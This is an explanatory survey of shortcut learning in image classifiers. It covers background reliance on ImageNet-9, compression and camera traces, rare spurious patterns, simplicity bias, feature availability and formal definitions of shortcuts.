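A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0 points, and the five ImageNet networks in the study ranged from 6 to 14. Xiao and colleagues tested whether narrower classes or more training pictures explained the smaller gaps. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it. They did not explain the rest of the difference.

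Xiao and colleagues also counted individual pictures. The network trained on the original set classified about 35% of them correctly in their original form but incorrectly on a random background, and they say the network needs the background to classify these pictures. That figure is probably too high, because the count has no Mixed-Same comparison and cutting out the objects may have made some unrecognisable. The original background caused the network to misclassify about 3% of the pictures.

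In a search for the most harmful backgrounds, 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case over a large choice of backgrounds, so it is a poor guide to how often a misleading background would turn up by chance. Some backgrounds misled the network on many different objects. The most effective insect background made it label 52% of the non-insect objects "insect".

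### Later results on the same test

In 2020, more accurate ImageNet networks tended to have smaller gaps, but later networks have only partly continued the trend. Aniraj and colleagues list a gap of 4.7 points for a ResNet-152 with a modern training procedure, and gaps of 6.0 and 5.3 points for a smaller and a larger DINOv2, which learned from a much larger collection without labels. The smaller DINOv2 has the same gap as the ResNet-50 of 2020, although it gets 87.1% of the Mixed-Rand pictures right, compared with 76.3%. A network can therefore become much better at recognising objects on strange backgrounds and still benefit just as much from a fitting background.

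Aniraj and colleagues reduced the gap to 2.4 points with a two-stage network. The first stage selects the regions that belong to the object, and the second processes only those regions. The remaining gap may exist because the first stage still uses the whole image to select the regions.

The choice of baseline can change which network looks best. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training a vision transformer on captioned pictures, each with a linear classifier trained on the original ImageNet-9 pictures.

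| Training method | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 96.0 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 18.7 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.4 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 18.1 | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 17.2 | 11.3 |

The paper measures the drop in accuracy from the original pictures, and by that measure LeVLJEPA is the least sensitive to backgrounds. By the background gap, SigLIP is very slightly less sensitive than LeVLJEPA. All three models' gaps are about twice as large as DINOv2's, but training the classifiers here on the nine-class pictures, whose backgrounds correlate with the labels, may have widened them.

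Nauen and colleagues used recombination to train networks. During training, their program pastes objects onto backgrounds from any class, after filling the hole each background's original object left. They report smaller gaps on ImageNet-9, mainly because accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds rose. However, they compared random backgrounds with the original ones, not with Mixed-Same, so a network that had merely got used to pasted pictures would also do better.

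Their results support the suspicion that editing caused most of the loss in the Mixed-Rand experiment. A small vision transformer trained only on recombined pictures reached 68.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding unedited photographs raised this to 81.2%, above the 79.1% it reached without any recombination.

ImageNet-9 has only two degrees of mismatch, since a background either fits the class or comes from a random one. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, made the mismatch gradual. They measured the distance between two classes by comparing the weights that a trained network uses to compute their scores,

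D = 1 − cosine similarity(wᵢ, wⱼ),

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the lists of weights for classes i and j. They averaged this distance over ten networks, after putting the values on a common scale. Then they pasted objects onto backgrounds from classes at different distances. For all 35 networks they tested, convolutional networks among them, accuracy declined as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 points between the nearest and the farthest backgrounds. The decline remained when they allowed for the object's size and position and for visible seams around it.

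This result depends partly on how one defines distance. The curves looked different when Bersch and colleagues took distances from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The effect seems to depend on how similar two classes look to a classifier, not on how closely related their names are. For a minority of backgrounds, often scenes of human surroundings, accuracy instead rose with distance.

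Li tested whether particular combinations of object and background are hard for networks in general, using eight kinds of each from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Li used twenty classifiers to find the hardest one-to-one pairing of objects with backgrounds, then tested that pairing on the other twenty with new photographs. For comparison, random pairings used the same objects and backgrounds equally often, so only the combinations differed. Among the 14 classifiers that passed the pasting check, average accuracy was 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one.

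Most of that drop came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. In the classifiers used to choose the pairing, putting aeroplanes on buildings lowered accuracy by 51 points compared with a plain grey background. For dogs, no background lowered accuracy by more than about two points, perhaps because ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds and a network has to rely on fine details of the animal to tell them apart.

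## How strong must a correlation be before a network picks it up?

The ImageNet-9 experiments show that a correlation can make a network learn a cue, but not how strong the correlation must be. Researchers test this by training many networks on versions of one dataset, varying either how strongly the cue correlates with the label or how many pictures contain the cue. There is no single threshold. In one study, altering three pictures out of 60,000 measurably changed a network's predictions. In another, a weak correlation between class and image compression across all of ImageNet did not noticeably lower accuracy.

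### How much two attributes share inside a network

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the lipstick detector, wanted to find biased representations without using any test pictures. Their method checks whether a network infers two attributes from the same activations. For a given picture, they approximate the score of attribute i as a weighted sum of the activations x in one convolutional layer:

Yᵢ ≈ vᵢ · x + βᵢ.

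The weights vᵢ come from the gradient of the score. The method keeps only a small set of activations that roughly reproduces the score, and sets the other weights to zero. The relation between attributes i and j in that picture is then the cosine similarity of their weights:

cᵢⱼ = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖).

A value near 1 means the same activations raise both scores, and a value near −1 means the activations that raise one score lower the other. "Smiling" and "black hair" should have a value near 0, because one depends on the mouth and the other on the hair. If the network infers both from the eyes, the value will move away from 0.

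Repeating this for many training pictures gives a distribution Q of cosines for each pair. To judge whether Q is reasonable, Zhang and colleagues sorted 597 pairs of face attributes into categories such as "not related" and "probably negative". The expected distribution P for a category is a bell curve with the mean and spread of the cosines of all its pairs. They measure the departure from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

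KL(P‖Q) = ∫ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)] dc,

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. An attribute's bias is its average divergence over all the pairs they sorted.

Because P comes from the network under examination, the method can only find outliers. If a flaw affected all unrelated pairs equally, it would shift P as well, and the method would miss it. The activations come from the first convolutional layer of AlexNet, which responds to edges and colours, so the cosine depends heavily on which part of the face the network uses. Two attributes that both depend on the mouth may look related even if the network handles each correctly.

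Like lipstick, "double chin" had one of the four most biased representations despite its low error of 4.5%.

### Seventy networks trained on biased data

To study how bias in the data leads to bias in the network, Zhang and colleagues picked ten pairs of attributes from the celebrity faces and ten from SUN Attribute, a collection of 14,000 photographs of scenes. For each pair, they removed a fraction τ of the pictures in which the two labels disagreed. At τ = 1, the labels always agree, so each attribute perfectly predicts the other. They trained 40 networks on faces, with τ set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and 30 on scenes, with τ set to one of the three higher values. In a dataset that starts out balanced, these four values would give correlations of 0.14, 0.33, 0.6 and 1.

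The divergence usually fell as τ fell, but it was not proportional to τ and varied widely between pairs. A small bias produced a very large divergence for "heavy makeup" and "pointy nose" but had no significant effect for "male" and "oval face". Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the network could easily extract the correct patterns for the latter pair.

Some of the spread between pairs may have other causes. Face attributes are already correlated in the full dataset, so the same τ produces different correlations for different pairs. Higher values of τ also leave fewer pictures to train on. Each pair and level had only one network, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed too.

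Another result from the same paper supports the main finding without relying on τ. Zhang and colleagues made two lists of attribute combinations on which a network trained on the unaltered faces was likely to fail, one based only on the distribution of labels in the data and the other on the divergences inside the network. Accuracy was 13.7 points lower than on ordinary pictures for the top five combinations from the label list, and 33.6 points lower for the top five from the network list. For scenes the gap was much smaller, with drops of 27.5 and 29.7 points across 40 combinations. So at least for faces, how often labels occurred together was a poor predictor of the network's errors.

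### Compression traces at set rates

Stojnić and colleagues had more control over their cue, because they could change it in every picture. They used 22 JPEG settings, which combine 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour. Each training picture got its class's setting with probability p, and a random setting otherwise. All versions of the dataset contain the same photographs, so only the link between setting and class changes.

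They took their measures from *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 47 image networks by an overlapping group. Encoding is how accurately a linear probe reads a technical property, such as the compression setting. For JPEG compression, the probe has to distinguish six levels, so guessing gives 16.7% accuracy.

Interference is the effect of compression on recognition. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels each test picture under two opposite arrangements. In one, the training pictures of the correct class have the same compression as the test picture and all the others have a different one. In the other, the pictures of the wrong classes have the same compression as the test picture. The measure is the difference between the two accuracies,

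Δ = |A(correct class shares the setting) − A(wrong classes share it)|,

which is zero if compression has no effect on the classifier's accuracy. Interference is closer to use than encoding is, since nothing but the compression differs between the arrangements. However, the output that changes belongs to the nearest-neighbour classifier, not to the network's own class units.

In a ResNet-50, encoding and interference both increased with p. Two vision transformers showed the same pattern, and so did a ResNet-50 trained on images whose size, rather than compression, depended on the class.

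Compression and class are also naturally correlated in unaltered ImageNet, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.047. In the manipulated versions V is roughly equal to p, so the natural correlation is about as strong as p = 5%. The probe identified the compression level with 37.3% accuracy in a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet, compared with close to chance at p = 0. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that ImageNet's weak natural correlations make the network encode compression.

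But p = 0 may not be a neutral baseline. At p = 0, pictures of every class appear with all 22 settings, which could teach a network to ignore compression. Some evidence for this comes from another of their experiments, in which they trained networks on pictures from an image generator, all saved with one fixed, high-quality setting. Compression could not correlate with the class, yet the probe still reached 29.9%. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator reproduced compression traces from its own training photographs. Another possibility is that networks encode compression to some extent unless their training data discourage it.

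They also compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on ImageNet-21k, where V is 0.067. In all four designs they tested, one convolutional and three transformers, the ImageNet-21k networks encoded more and showed more interference. This fits the explanation, but the two datasets also differ in size and classes.

### Traces that nobody manipulated

As the link between compression and class grew stronger, probes also became better at reading properties that Stojnić and colleagues had not manipulated, including how much a picture had been resized, which company made the camera, and how wide the lens opening was. The network apparently became more sensitive to fine pixel-level detail in general, rather than learning a detector for just 22 settings.

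Probes could easily read the compression level after the second of the ResNet-50's five blocks, and more easily after the third, whether or not the training data strongly linked compression to class. In the deeper blocks, the probes' accuracy fell in the network trained on unaltered ImageNet but kept rising in the one trained with the strong link. So the correlation had more effect on whether the later layers kept the traces than on whether the early layers picked them up. The same happened with resizing, although it had no strong link to the class in either dataset.

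Experimenters can rewrite a picture's compression, but not the camera that took it. To vary the link between camera settings and content, Stojnić and colleagues selected photographs from Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. About 40 million of these came with camera data. The researchers grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They then made three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each:

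| Subset | How they chose the pictures | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | topics evened out within each combination of camera settings | 0.166 |
| Baseline | at random | 0.255 |
| Stronger | only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination | 0.396 |

They trained a ResNet-50 on each subset to match pictures with captions. To measure interference, they used 730 pairs of photographs from Ramos and colleagues, each showing one scene taken with a smartphone and with an older digital camera. The network is given one photograph of a pair and has to find the other among distractors. Interference is the difference in its success between when the distractors come from the same type of camera and when they come from the other type.

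The stronger subset consistently led to more interference, and the weaker one tended to lead to less. Recognition was best after training on the weaker subset and worst after training on the stronger one. Encoding showed no clear trend, so if the researchers had only used probes, they might have concluded that the strength of the link made no difference. This comparison is less controlled than the one with JPEG settings because the three subsets contain different photographs.

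### Changing the pictures during training

How much a network picks up depends on more than the strength of the correlation. Ramos and colleagues noticed that networks trained without labels on heavily altered copies of pictures were among the least sensitive to compression. They suspected that these alterations, known as augmentation, destroy the traces that compression leaves. Stojnić and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on unaltered ImageNet with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey added to the usual procedure. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

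| Measure | Guessing | Usual training | With added alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding: JPEG compression | 16.7 | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| Encoding: resizing | 33.3 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Encoding: camera maker | 11.1 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Encoding: aperture | 5.9 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Interference: JPEG compression | – | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Interference: resizing | – | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Interference: camera type | – | 3.5 | 1.6 |
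| Accuracy on ImageNet | 0.1 | 78.2 | 77.3 |

Interference fell by about half or more, while probe performance fell much less. Both columns used the same dataset, so the same correlation can have quite different effects depending on the training procedure. Blurring alone noticeably reduced sensitivity to compression and resizing but hardly affected sensitivity to the camera.

The altered training also raised accuracy on drawings and other unusual renderings of ImageNet classes, for instance from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Stojnić and colleagues link this gain to the reduced reliance on traces, but training on grey and blurred pictures could easily help with sketches for other reasons.

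### A few pictures among tens of thousands

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, varied how often a cue occurs instead of how reliable it is. They chose a target class, added a fixed pattern to n of its training pictures and left all other classes unchanged. Some patterns were small, and others were random noise over the whole picture. They varied n from 1 to 5,000 for two collections of 60,000 small pictures, one of handwritten digits (MNIST) and one of garments, and from 1 to 1,000 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

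Their main measure, the *spurious score*, is the share of test pictures x for which

f(x with the pattern) − f(x) > 0.1,

where f is the predicted probability of the target class. A rise from 2% to 13% counts, even though the predicted label stays the same.

With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly as the number of patterned training pictures went from zero to three, in all three collections and for both target classes tried in each. Errors increased only with more patterned pictures. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test pictures from the other classes, accuracy was lower than on clean pictures even with no patterned pictures in training, because heavy noise makes a picture harder to recognise. It began to fall further at around 10 to 100 patterned training pictures. Accuracy on clean test pictures hardly changed.

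The figure of three pictures comes from experiments in which only the CIFAR-10 network, a small ResNet, was convolutional. The networks for digits and garments were fully connected. When Yang and colleagues compared designs using a small pattern, only the fully connected networks learned it from fewer than 100 pictures. A convolutional network for digits and garments needed slightly more, and the ResNets and VGG16, another deep convolutional network, did not learn it.

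They suggest that some network designs react more strongly than others to a few changed pixels, and should therefore be more prone to learning small patterns. But their own test fits this poorly, because the fully connected networks were the least affected by missing pixels and still learned the pattern fastest.

Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the grass and dumbbell examples. It used NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled with both an object and a context, such as autumn, grass or dim light. They removed all training photographs with a particular context, then put back a few that all showed the same class. If the only autumn photographs show aeroplanes, a network may label a bear among autumn leaves as an aeroplane. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and counted how many test photographs of other classes in that context it labelled as the class they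 had put back. In five of nine trials, ten photographs were enough to raise this count significantly. For grass and dim light, 100 photographs were enough in every trial.

This is stronger evidence than the spurious score, because the measure counts wrong labels and the photographs are real. But some contexts were harder to learn than others. In the other four trials, ten photographs had no significant effect.

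### Rare cues and unreliable cues

The studies disagree partly because a rare cue can still be perfectly reliable. With three patterned digits out of 60,000, the correlation between pattern and class is only about 0.02, less than half the association between compression and class in ordinary ImageNet. But the pattern never occurs outside its class, so it identifies the class with certainty wherever it appears. A compression setting can't identify a class even at p = 100%. With 22 settings for 1,000 classes, about 45 classes share each setting, and the network has to tell them apart by other features.

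Stojnić and colleagues also varied how consistently classes were linked to their settings. They either linked every class loosely to its setting, or linked some classes completely and gave pictures of all other classes random settings. Complete links in some classes seemed to affect both encoding and interference more than loose links in all of them. A single correlation for the whole dataset would not show this difference.

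### Cues that are easy to extract

Among the patterns that Yang and colleagues tested, those that changed the image more tended to have higher spurious scores. The correlation between the average size of the change and the average score ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 across datasets. On CIFAR-10, the strongest noise changed an image more than five times as much as the largest of the small patterns. The three-image result therefore applies to a very conspicuous cue.

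They also analysed a linear classifier for two classes, in which a share γ of the target class has the pattern. Let R be the squared size of the pattern divided by the variance of the noise in the inputs that contain it. For small γ and without regularisation, solving the regression gives a shift in the classifier's score of approximately

K · q / (1 + q), where q = γR/2.

The shift levels off at K. If 1% of the class has the pattern, the shift reaches 71% of K when R = 500 (q = 2.5) but only 5% of K when R = 10 (q = 0.05). K gets smaller as the core feature becomes more reliable, which is consistent with the small effect for "male" and "oval face". Yang and colleagues don't claim that the analysis extends to neural networks.

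Other work on neural networks has also found that ease of extraction matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it, which it calls availability, and found that availability could outweigh predictive power. But the two are hard to separate completely. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for a small two-layer network, that a simple cue inevitably dominates a more complex core feature when the cue's correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

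### The same cue, measured in two ways

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, measured how much networks relied on a cue as its correlation with the class varied. They overlaid each CIFAR-10 photograph with one of ten textures, which matched the class in a set share of the training pictures. With ten classes, 10% would match by chance. They then tested the networks on pictures whose texture matched the wrong class, and counted how often the answer agreed with the texture and how often with the object.

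They did this for two convolutional networks that they trained in full and for linear classifiers that they fitted to fixed representations. Most of these representations came from networks trained earlier on other data. The figures are average percentages.

| Texture matches the class | Full training: follows texture | Full training: follows object | Fixed representation: follows texture | Fixed representation: follows object |
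|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 | 30.5 | 4.9 | 56.9 |
| 25% | 29.0 | 24.3 | 9.9 | 55.2 |
| 50% | 55.8 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 50.8 |
| 75% | 74.7 | 8.8 | 29.3 | 44.9 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 11.4 |

Fully trained networks based more of their answers on the texture than on the object even when the two matched in only a quarter of the training pictures. Networks with fixed representations still relied more on the object at 75%, probably because most of these representations already contained good object features, whereas the fully trained networks had to learn objects and textures at the same time. The fully trained networks learned the objects poorly, recognising only 30.5% of them even when the texture was uninformative. A better-trained network might therefore rely less on texture at the same match rate.

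The results with fixed representations also show why the threshold for encoding a feature can differ from the threshold for using it. The representation encoded the same information about the texture in all five rows, so a probe for texture would have given the same result each time. Only the classifier on top changed, and the share of answers that followed the texture rose from 5% to 86%.

The networks' reliance on texture also changed quickly with new data. Park and colleagues took the fully trained networks from the 10% row and trained them further on pictures in which the texture strongly predicted the class. After one pass through these pictures, the share of answers that followed the texture rose from 6.8% to 82.7%.

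Unlearning a cue may be harder than learning it. Yang and colleagues took networks that had learned the strongest noise pattern and trained them for another 70 passes without the patterned pictures, but the spurious score stayed about the same. None of the remaining pictures show the pattern with another class, so training on them gives the network no evidence against the link.

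## Which feature does a network learn when two predict the label?

If every dumbbell in a dataset comes with an arm, a network can fit its training pictures by learning the dumbbell, the arm or both. Each feature predicts the label perfectly, so the strength of the correlation can't explain which one the network learns. In experiments with artificial data, networks have mostly learned the feature that was easier to extract, sometimes even when it predicted the label less well. Researchers have defined how easy a feature is to extract in several ways, which don't always agree.

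### Shapes, textures and colours

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen studied this with images in which they controlled every feature. Each picture in their Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. The shape appears at a random position and angle, and the texture has a random angle of its own. The dataset has 100 versions of each combination, for a total of 100,000 pictures. A second dataset shows large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

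Two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, were trained to identify one feature, the *target*, while the other features varied independently of it. Linear probes, one for each feature, were then fitted to each network's later layers. The probes were trained on pictures in which the features were uncorrelated, so a probe for shape couldn't succeed by using colour.

The probes worked well even on untrained networks with random weights. They read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, shape less well and texture least well, though still far better than chance. The order was the same for ResNet-50. Colour probably has this advantage because even a random filter responds differently to red and blue. For the letters, accuracy at the same AlexNet layer was above 60% for both features, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

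Training raised the probes' accuracy for the target feature wherever it wasn't already perfect, and lowered it for the other features. Hermann and Lampinen call these changes enhancement and suppression. The suppression was only partial, since the probes' accuracy for the other features stayed above chance. But the networks lost some of the information they had before training, although losing it had no obvious benefit for the task.

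### When both features are perfect predictors

In the next experiment, Hermann and Lampinen paired shape with colour, and separately shape with texture, so that each value of one feature always appeared with the same value of the other. If every triangle is red and every trapezoid orange, for example, a network can learn the label from either shape or colour. Probes decoded colour from the trained networks much more accurately than shape, and shape much more accurately than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks.

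The less favoured feature could even become harder to decode during training. After AlexNet was trained on shape and colour together, probes decoded shape less accurately from two of its layers than they had before training, even though shape predicted every label. The appendix to *What shapes feature representations?* reports the same result for a late layer of ResNet-50.

This ranking is based on only two pairs of features, as Hermann and Lampinen did not pair colour with texture. How easy each feature is also depends on how one draws it, so subtler colours or bolder textures might have changed the order.

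These results also concern only what the networks encode, not what they use. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested use with simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly during training. Their test pictures combined the features freely, and they scored the network's answers once for each feature:

accₖ = share of all combinations in which the answer agrees with feature k.

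With three classes, a network that follows only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other feature.

A fully connected network and a vision transformer relied almost entirely on colour. A ResNet-20, the convolutional network in the study, also relied most on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. Ten runs from different starting weights gave much the same ranking. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out, size took its place.

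They explain the ranking by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a rule. Earlier theoretical work had shown that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. No method can compute this length exactly for every rule, but their estimates correlated well with which features the networks learned.

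Hermann and Lampinen also weakened the link between two features. The target feature still predicted the label perfectly, but the second feature matched it in only a set share of the pictures. At 50%, for example, half of the triangles were red and the rest had other colours. Training lowered the probes' accuracy for the second feature or left it unchanged, and the effect was about the same at almost every match rate. The exception was 90%, where accuracy rose slightly.

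Stojnić and colleagues had found a steadier increase when they linked JPEG settings to ImageNet classes. The difficulty of the main task may explain the difference. Naming one of seven shapes is easy, so a second feature adds little, whereas sorting photographs into 1,000 classes is hard enough that even a weak hint helps.

### An easy feature against a more reliable one

To control difficulty more precisely, Hermann and Lampinen replaced the pictures with lists of 32 ones and zeros. The first 16 numbers contained an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other 16 contained a hard feature, the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two numbers, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither number predicts the XOR by itself, so no weighted sum can extract it, and a network needs a hidden layer to do so.

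The hard feature agreed with the label in 90% of the examples. For the easy feature, this share was varied from 50% to 100%. A small fully connected network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was a poor predictor. At 80%, it already relied more on the easy feature, even though the hard one was still more reliable.

Preferring the easy feature makes the network less accurate. When the easy feature predicts the label 80% of the time, the two features disagree in 26% of the examples. The hard feature is right in 18% and the easy one in 8%, so the network would do best by always following the hard one. A shortage of training data can't fully explain the preference, because the network learned the hard feature from the same number of examples when the easy one was uninformative.

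When the network didn't use the hard feature, linear probes could hardly decode it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Probes could decode the easy feature even when it was unrelated to the label. A successful probe for an easy feature is therefore especially weak evidence that the network uses it.

Easy features may gain an advantage early in training. In one set of runs, the easy feature matched the label in only 65% of examples. Before training, a probe could read it with about 75% accuracy but could not read the hard feature at all. The networks learned the easy feature first and then shifted towards the hard one, though never completely. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which used simpler versions of the Trifeature shapes and textures, also links what networks represent to how complex the features are and when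 the networks learn them.

### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules. Many researchers had seen it as a reason why large networks generalise well instead of memorising their data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also make networks fragile.

They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. For example, if a feature is a single number that is negative for one class and positive for the other, one cut at zero separates them. If the classes instead alternate in five bands along the number line, separating them takes four cuts, so this second feature is more complex, although it predicts the label just as well.

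Shah and colleagues built datasets with one simple feature and many complex ones. To test which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's value with its value from a randomly chosen example and left everything else unchanged. Performance fell to chance when they replaced the simple feature, but replacing all the complex ones had no effect, even when there were 249 of them.

In another dataset from Shah and colleagues, a classifier could reach only 95% accuracy using the simple feature but 100% using any one of the complex features. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature alone and classified about 95% of new examples correctly. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%. Shah and colleagues also proved that, in a network with one hidden layer trained on a similar but smaller dataset, the weights on the complex feature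 hardly move from their random starting values.

In their best-known dataset, images in one class have a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and images in the other have a 1 above a truck. Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using the digits alone. Swapping the vehicles left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, although GoogLeNet distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it was given only the vehicles.

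This looks like a much stronger effect than the partial suppression in the Trifeature experiments, but Hermann and Lampinen measured what the networks encoded, whereas Shah and colleagues measured what they used. The digits also had a slight advantage, because the networks could predict the label perfectly from them but only about 95% of the time from the vehicles, judging by GoogLeNet.

The definition is also hard to apply to photographs. Shah and colleagues treat the vehicles as the complex half by analogy with their number datasets. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial data because researchers lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a method based on a network's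 dominant spectral components gets networks to respond to the vehicles in this task.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature can be easy to extract because it is large, bright or repeated across the picture, as well as because its boundary is simple. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues therefore distinguish a feature's *predictivity* from its *availability* in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability covers whatever else makes a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity would justify.

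To control both, they generated data from two hidden numbers, z_c for the core feature and z_s for the shortcut. The label y is 1 or −1, and each number follows a bell curve with mean yμ and variance 1. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its number has the same sign as the label, so a larger μ means a higher ρ. The network doesn't receive the two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

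x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions. The factors α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature appears in the input, and their ratio α_s/α_c is the shortcut's relative availability.

Suppose the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The best possible classifier then gives z_c about two and a half times as much weight as z_s. Making the shortcut 64 times as strong doesn't change this, because the classifier only has to divide by 64. But when Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained fully connected networks with these values, the networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would. This excess is their measure of *shortcut bias*:

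bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

Reliance is −1 if the answers follow only the core feature and 1 if they follow only the shortcut. Subtracting the best classifier's reliance matters because some use of the shortcut can be justified when it carries extra information about the label.

Deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks without nonlinear units had relatively little, and a mathematical analysis by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues suggests why. They calculated how sensitive the output of a very wide network with one hidden layer is to each feature. In a linear network, the output is always equally sensitive to both. In a network that sets negative values to zero, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ.

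In the example, μ is 1.28 for the core feature and 1.04 for the shortcut. By this rule, the shortcut dominates once it is about 1.24 times as strong as the core feature. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, so the threshold may differ in practice.

They then turned the two numbers into pictures of a circle and a square. The shortcut determined the circle's colour and the core feature determined the square's, while the size of each shape set how available its feature was. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too much on the circle when it was larger than the square, even when the circle predicted the label less well. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than the object does, so the same effect may explain why networks learn them so easily.

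Availability is harder to measure in a dataset that wasn't designed for measuring it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found on Waterbirds that its measure can miss a shortcut if the network learns another one first.

### Formal definitions of a shortcut

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* notes that the field has no agreed definition of a shortcut and sorts the existing definitions into three groups. A shortcut may be a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, or a feature that tiny changes to the input can destroy. A feature can meet one definition but not another. For example, the brightness of the night predicts the tides without causing them, so it would be a shortcut under the second definition but not under the first.

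The paper's own definition compares two features, A and B, using pairs of pictures. For pairs that differ in A but agree in B, it computes

S_A = (share of pairs that get the same answer) − (share of pairs that have the same label).

S_B is the same quantity for pairs that differ in B but agree in A. Feature A is a shortcut relative to B if S_A < S_B, and the shortcut bias is (S_B − S_A)/2.

In Colored-MNIST, for example, handwritten digits are red or green, and the label is whether the digit is below five. Suppose a network uses only the colour. Two low digits in different colours have the same label but get different answers, so S_colour = 0 − 1 = −1. A low digit and a high digit in the same colour have different labels but get the same answer, so S_digit = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the maximum. For a network that uses only the digit, S_colour, S_digit and the bias are all 0.

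This definition is precise and easy to apply once someone has labelled both features. But it depends on the network as well as the data, so colour can be a shortcut for one network and not for another trained on the same pictures. It is also very broad, because the paper proves that if a core feature exists, any network that gets some but not all answers right has a shortcut. The proof uses the network's own answer as the shortcut feature, so even haphazard mistakes would count. A core feature must also separate the classes without exception, and a class such as "car" may have no such feature.

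### The order of learning

The same paper models training as a game in which every training picture is a player. Each picture has two strategies, which are to push the network to strengthen a part that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. The payoff is the drop in the network's error on that picture after the next training step. Over time, more pictures adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, though occasionally one switches at random.

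Which feature the network learns depends on how many pictures each training step uses. Under certain conditions on how far training has already strengthened each part, the network's predictions for all pictures end up following the shortcut if each step uses the whole training set, and the core feature if each step uses a small random batch.

The paper tests these ideas on Colored-MNIST, where the colour matches the label in 90% of the pictures. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation in the pixels and the digit class for 16.6%. Consistent with this, networks learned the colour quickly and the digit only later. A fully connected network trained in batches of 128 classified 98.06% of new pictures correctly, compared with 97.10% for one trained on the whole set at each step.

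That difference is small, and the new pictures had the same correlation, so it is weak evidence that the first network relied less on colour. The gradients, which show how each picture would change the network's weights, provide better evidence. They clustered by digit after training in batches, but still clustered by colour after training on the whole set at once.

Small batches can't be a sufficient remedy, since nearly all image networks train on them and many still rely on accompanying features. The paper suggests this may be because it is very hard for a network to stop relying on a shortcut once it has learned a great deal about it early on. The theory also assumes that the network has separate parts for the two features, which real networks may not have.

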